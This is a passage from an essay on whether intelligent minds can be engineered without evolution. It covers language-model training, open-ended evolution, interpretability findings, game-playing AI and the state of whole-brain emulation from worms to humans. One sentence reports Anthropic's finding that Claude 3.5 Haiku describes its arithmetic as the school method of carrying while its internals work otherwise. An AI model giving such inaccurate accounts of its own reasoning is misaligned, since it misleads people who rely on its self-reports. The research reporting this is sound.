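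Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". *Grown, Not Crafted*, the online companion to a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs are code but violate many assumptions people make about human inventions. According to Lawfare's review of the book, they consider this way of making AI one of the main sources of danger, because engineers arrange billions of numbers without deciding what goals the resulting AI will have.

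The description fits the weights well, but a wheat seed already carries instructions that evolved, while a new network's weights are random. Everything that turns them into a model comes from the training procedure and the data, which developers choose. Developers can change the model by changing either, although they often can't predict the result.

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, puts more weight on the human contribution. He calls language models "ghosts", imperfect replicas distilled from human documents, and points out that people select the later training data and tune the reward systems. In an interview that Simon Willison quotes, he says that developers train these models by having them imitate humans, not by evolution. Like CeSIA, he compares a model's first stage of training on text to what evolution gives an animal's brain, calling it "our crappy evolution". According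 to thezvi's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy concludes that animals are no precedent for a machine that learns everything from experience.

A language model's weights are therefore still neither designed nor evolved. The lineage of language models does evolve, much as Butler's watches did, because developers across the field copy successful layouts, change them slightly and keep what works.

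### Open-ended evolution

Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, two researchers in artificial evolution, think that optimising a fixed objective misses what made natural evolution creative. Evolution had no target, and kept producing new kinds of organism that became the starting points for others. Stanley and Joel Lehman tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. Rewarding robots for getting closer to the exit led them into dead ends, and the search solved the hardest maze in 3 of 40 runs. The search solved it in 39 of 40 when robots were instead rewarded for reaching places no earlier robot had reached.

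In *AI-GAs* (2019), Clune proposed systems that would invent their own network layouts, learning methods and training environments. He argued that this might be the fastest way to general AI, because researchers who design the components separately must find all of them and work out how to combine them. Clune also helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose archive of variants comes from this line of research. The system's results support keeping variants that seem inferior, but its agents were still optimized for one fixed score.

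Language models are strong evidence against the claim that competence requires open-ended evolution, because training them on the fixed objective of predicting text has produced very general abilities. Stanley and Clune can still argue that the internal structure of such models is worse than their performance suggests. In 2025 they and two colleagues compared small networks that draw pictures. Visitors to a website had bred one set by repeatedly choosing images they liked, with no final picture in mind. Gradient descent trained another set to draw the same pictures. In a bred network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth, but similar changes to the trained version mostly distorted the picture. The comparison involved tiny networks and human choices, so it is only weak evidence about large models.

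### Explaining the learned parts

If researchers could explain what training produces, they might be able to specify a mind that was first learned. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of trained networks, has explained some small parts of networks well enough to specify them. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI studied the curve-detecting units in an image network, then wrote the weights for a set of curve detectors by hand. The handwritten detectors worked much like the learned ones.

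In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained almost completely how a very small network works. They had trained it to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. The network learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles using trigonometric formulas. A person could have designed this method, but the researchers had to discover it by studying the network's weights.

Large language models are much harder to understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers particular questions. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit, then combines them to get 95. When it is asked how it got the answer, its reply describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts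 they tried, and that even these explanations captured only part of what happened.

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a popular technique for finding concepts inside AI models was worse than a much simpler one at detecting harmful requests. Later that year, OpenAI researchers trained models in which almost all the weights are zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks were about sixteen times smaller than in ordinary models and far easier to understand, but training these models to the same ability took much more computation.

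Researchers can therefore explain small networks in full and some of the mechanisms in large ones. Nobody has come close to rewriting a whole language model as a program that people understand. The hand-written curve detectors show that people can rewrite a learned part by hand, but the designers learned what to write by studying a network trained on data.

### Borrowed intelligence

Language models learn from text that evolved minds wrote. A critic of the claim that minds can be engineered can therefore argue that developers have copied the results of evolution without finding a replacement for it. According to Karpathy, Sutton doubts that language models follow the bitter lesson at all, because human text is finite and carries human bias. Sutton would prefer a machine that learns from its own experience.

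Games offer the clearest tests, because a program can learn them without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, began by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and knew only the rules. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the earlier version by 100 games to none. A similar network that DeepMind trained on expert games was better at predicting human moves but weaker at playing, which suggests that human examples were not just unnecessary for learning Go but probably a hindrance.

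Karpathy replies that Go is a simple, closed world, so we can infer little about the real world from success there. Results from StarCraft II support him to some extent. The game is far more complicated than Go, and DeepMind found that AlphaStar did much worse when it couldn't start by imitating human players.

Language models have also learned some skills without human demonstrations. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained to reason by rewarding correct answers, without showing it worked examples at that stage. Its score on a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. But R1-Zero had started as an ordinary model trained on human text, including a great deal of mathematics.

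The objection succeeds against the claim that engineers have produced general competence without help from evolved minds. It is weaker against the engineering claim as defined here, which requires only that people make a mind without running an evolutionary process. Human children also depend on borrowed knowledge. A child who grew up without other people would never learn calculus, yet we still regard a mathematician's intelligence as her own. However, her evolved brain learns from far less text than a language model needs.

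A system that learned general skills entirely from artificial data would be a better answer to the critic. TabPFN, which German researchers described in *Nature* in January 2025, does this for one narrow skill, predicting missing values in tables. They trained it on about 130 million artificial data sets and no real ones. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in a few seconds than standard methods did after four hours of tuning. But people wrote the program that generated the artificial tables and decided what kinds of cause and effect it would contain.

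## Copying a brain instead of designing a mind

Whole brain emulation would rely on evolution far more than language models do, because it would copy an evolved brain and run the copy on a computer. It wouldn't require a theory of intelligence or a new evolutionary search, but researchers would still need to know how neurons work and which details of a brain matter. If copying the neurons and their connections is enough, Landgrebe and Smith's objection that nobody can measure 10^26 particles doesn't apply.

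### From tissue to program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target by any means, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a person's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent something. An emulation of the person's brain would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

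Making an emulation takes six steps, and progress on them is very uneven:

1. Preserve the brain. Chemicals can fix tissue well enough for a microscope to show the synapses, but nobody knows whether fixed tissue keeps everything a memory depends on. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, supports a campaign offering $100,000 for the first convincing reading of a non-trivial memory from a static brain map.
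2. Image it. A machine cuts the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, and electron microscopes photograph each one. Laboratories have imaged the whole brains of flies and young zebrafish this way, but only small pieces of mammalian brains.
3. Trace the connections. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes. A fly neuron took about 11 hours of human work in 2018, and a later project cut this to 19 minutes.
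4. Infer how each neuron behaves. The images show little of the chemistry that makes a synapse strong or weak, so researchers also record activity while the animal is alive. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch single impulses.
5. Simulate the network. One graphics processor can run an insect's entire nervous system.
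6. Check the copy against the animal. Researchers can compare it with recordings they didn't use to build it, with behaviour, and with what happens when they switch particular neurons on or off. The field has no agreed standard for passing.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

John White and colleagues published the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. No program yet reproduces the full behaviour of its 302 neurons, although any laptop could run a network that small.

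The main reason is that the wiring doesn't determine the activity. Many of the worm's neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages, and researchers have directly measured the electrical properties of only a few of them. Its genome also encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, molecules that can carry signals between neurons that have no synapse connecting them. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and watched the others respond. They measured 23,433 pairs and found that signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted.

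Recording the missing activity is hard because a moving worm bends, and its neurons move with it. One of the better data sets covers about 150 neurons in each of some 60 worms, for 16 minutes per worm, at fewer than two images a second. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can also vary between two worms of the same age, so a model that pools data from many worms may not match any of them.

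Partial models have improved. BAAIWorm, from 2024, connects 136 simulated neurons to a body with 96 muscles and reproduces the zigzag path of a worm following a chemical trail. Its developers adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings, but different adjustments might have fitted equally well. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the group's scaling trend holds, predicting two minutes would take recordings from around 8,400 worms.

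Zanichelli and colleagues blame the slow progress on immature recording methods and on scattered laboratories, none of which has all the necessary skills. This seems right, so the worm is poor evidence that emulation is impossible, though it is good evidence that a connectome alone is not enough.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Correcting the connectome took 33 person-years. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built a working model of 127,400 of those neurons with very few assumptions.

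Each model neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage reaches −45. An impulse from one neuron raises or lowers the next one's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and the effect then decays. Software had predicted from the images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. The only adjustable number was the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the model. At the chosen value, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

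When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. After they shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 runs. The model also predicted that a little-understood class of taste neurons, which other studies had linked to attraction to salt, would suppress feeding, and experiments on real flies confirmed this.

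Of the model's 164 testable predictions, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, but this figure makes the model look better than it is. Most of the predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types, which tested whether activating each type would make a fly extend its proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, but only 14 types had the effect, so someone who answered "no" every time would have been right about 92. Better evidence for the model is that it predicted 11 types would have the effect, and 10 of them did. Outside the screen, its accuracy was 84 per cent.

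The model's neurons are silent until something activates them, so it misses effects that depend on inhibiting an already active neuron. It also has no neuropeptides, hunger or learning. Shiu and colleagues don't expect its exact firing rates to be accurate. Their result probably looks so much better than the worm's because they asked the coarser question of which neurons respond along a fairly short path from taste to muscle.

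### Flies in simulated bodies

In March 2026, Eon Systems, the company where Shiu now works, connected this model to a virtual fly that walks, grooms and feeds. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company had not released the code linking brain to body and planned to emulate a mouse within two years.

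The brain model does less in this demonstration than the video suggests. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the model sends commands something like "go forward" or "turn left", and the body's software computes the leg movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon simulated none of them. Eon acknowledged this, and also that it had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand.

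In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, even though the connectome came from a worm. A peer reviewer took the paper's main target to be Eon and called the company's talk of "brain uploading" deceptive. Eon's system doesn't rely on the same kind of trained translator, so the experiment doesn't directly refute the company's claims. But it does show that checking behaviour alone can't distinguish a brain emulation from a system that only moves like the animal.

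A newer connectome, of a male fly, includes the nerve cord and has about 166,000 neurons. Its release led to a wave of videos in September 2026 in which virtual flies played computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace had no full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on one piece of music and made little use of what it saw. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Still, the new map lets researchers include the neurons that turn commands into steps, which Eon's model lacked.

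### From fly to mouse to human

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2 per cent of the whole brain. An international team published the map in April 2025 after seven years' work. The Allen Institute, one of the partners, estimates that the piece contains around 4 kilometres of wiring. It has about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain, but 523 million synapses, ten times as many as the fly's. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of these neurons in the living mouse. By January 2025 people had corrected the map's tracing of only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals between neurons.

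The next table applies two prices per neuron to whole brains. The higher price is the recent cost for young zebrafish, and the lower is what *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects for about 2030.

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume, cubic millimetres | 0.04 | about 500 | about 1.2 million |
| Image data at 10-nanometre resolution | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |
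| Cost at $100 a neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Cost at $1 a neuron | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |

The price per neuron was about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and has since halved roughly every five years. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months. At the old rate it would reach $1 around 2060, which fits the expectation in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that human emulation is a few decades away.

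Even $1 a neuron may be too optimistic for mammals. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly but about 12,500 times the brain volume, and the cost of imaging depends on volume. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 microscopes running for five years. Correcting the tracing would add $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so imaging one at the same cost per unit of volume would take $480 billion to $720 billion.

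Better software could remove most of the correction cost. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest methods bring it down to about the cost of imaging, at least for pieces of a cubic millimetre. If this held for whole brains, mapping a mouse brain would cost roughly half a billion dollars and a human brain about a trillion. Eon's two-year plan for a mouse looks very optimistic, since current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the mouse brain.

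Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Simulating a whole mouse brain with simple model neurons takes about 10^14 operations per second, which one processor can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory, which is several times what that processor has. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives about 10^17 operations per second for a human brain, a thousand times Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Both estimates can be right, because imitating every neuron may take far more computation than doing the brain's work efficiently.

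Researchers have already run networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. One network of 86 billion simple neurons ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, at least 65 times slower than real time. Its connections were based on brain scans and statistics instead of a synapse map, so it wasn't a copy of any particular person's brain. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a supercomputer model of mouse cortex that is useful for "virtual experiments" but isn't a copy of a particular mouse's brain either.

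The hardest problem is inferring how the neurons behave. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow at most about a million neurons near the surface of a mouse's brain. No foreseeable method could record all the neurons in a human's. Researchers would have to predict each neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, using rules learned from smaller animals. A young zebrafish may provide the first good test of this approach in a vertebrate. One team recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours and is now mapping the same fish's neural connections.

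### What a copy would prove

A working emulation of a human brain would prove that people can manufacture a competent mind without running an evolutionary process. It would also refute Lucas, and Landgrebe and Smith, because an ordinary program could do whatever the original person could. People who think experience needs a living body could still doubt that the emulation felt anything.

A working copy of a human brain would not show that anyone can design a mind. The engineers would have specified the scanner and the equations for a neuron, but evolution and one person's life would have specified everything that made the copy intelligent. The copy would therefore support the same part of the engineering claim as a trained language model does, that people can build intelligence without designing it. A failed copy would show even less, because the engineers might have left out a detail that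 matters.

Improving a copy is a separate problem from making one. Present models would first have to regain abilities that the animal already has. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories because its connections never change. Eon's Michael Andregg expects digital minds to run much faster than brains because transistors are much faster than neurons. That comparison leaves out the many operations needed to imitate each neuron. A faster copy would get more done in a day, but it couldn't solve anything the original couldn't solve with enough time.

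Copies could also work in parallel. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers whether they might increase the amount of trusted human thinking available while more powerful AI is being developed. But more copies don't make any one mind more intelligent, and a better scanner only makes a copy more faithful. Copying therefore isn't the kind of improvable method that Chalmers's argument requires.

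To go further, someone would have to change the copied brain. Trying random changes and keeping the ones that help would be an evolutionary process, so engineering the changes would require understanding which ones help. An emulation would make that much easier to learn, because researchers could record every neuron at once and repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting state. Shiu and colleagues did this on a small scale by silencing 200 model neurons one at a time to find the ones that feeding depends on. If the same method worked on a copy of a human brain, people might learn enough from an evolved mind to design a new one.
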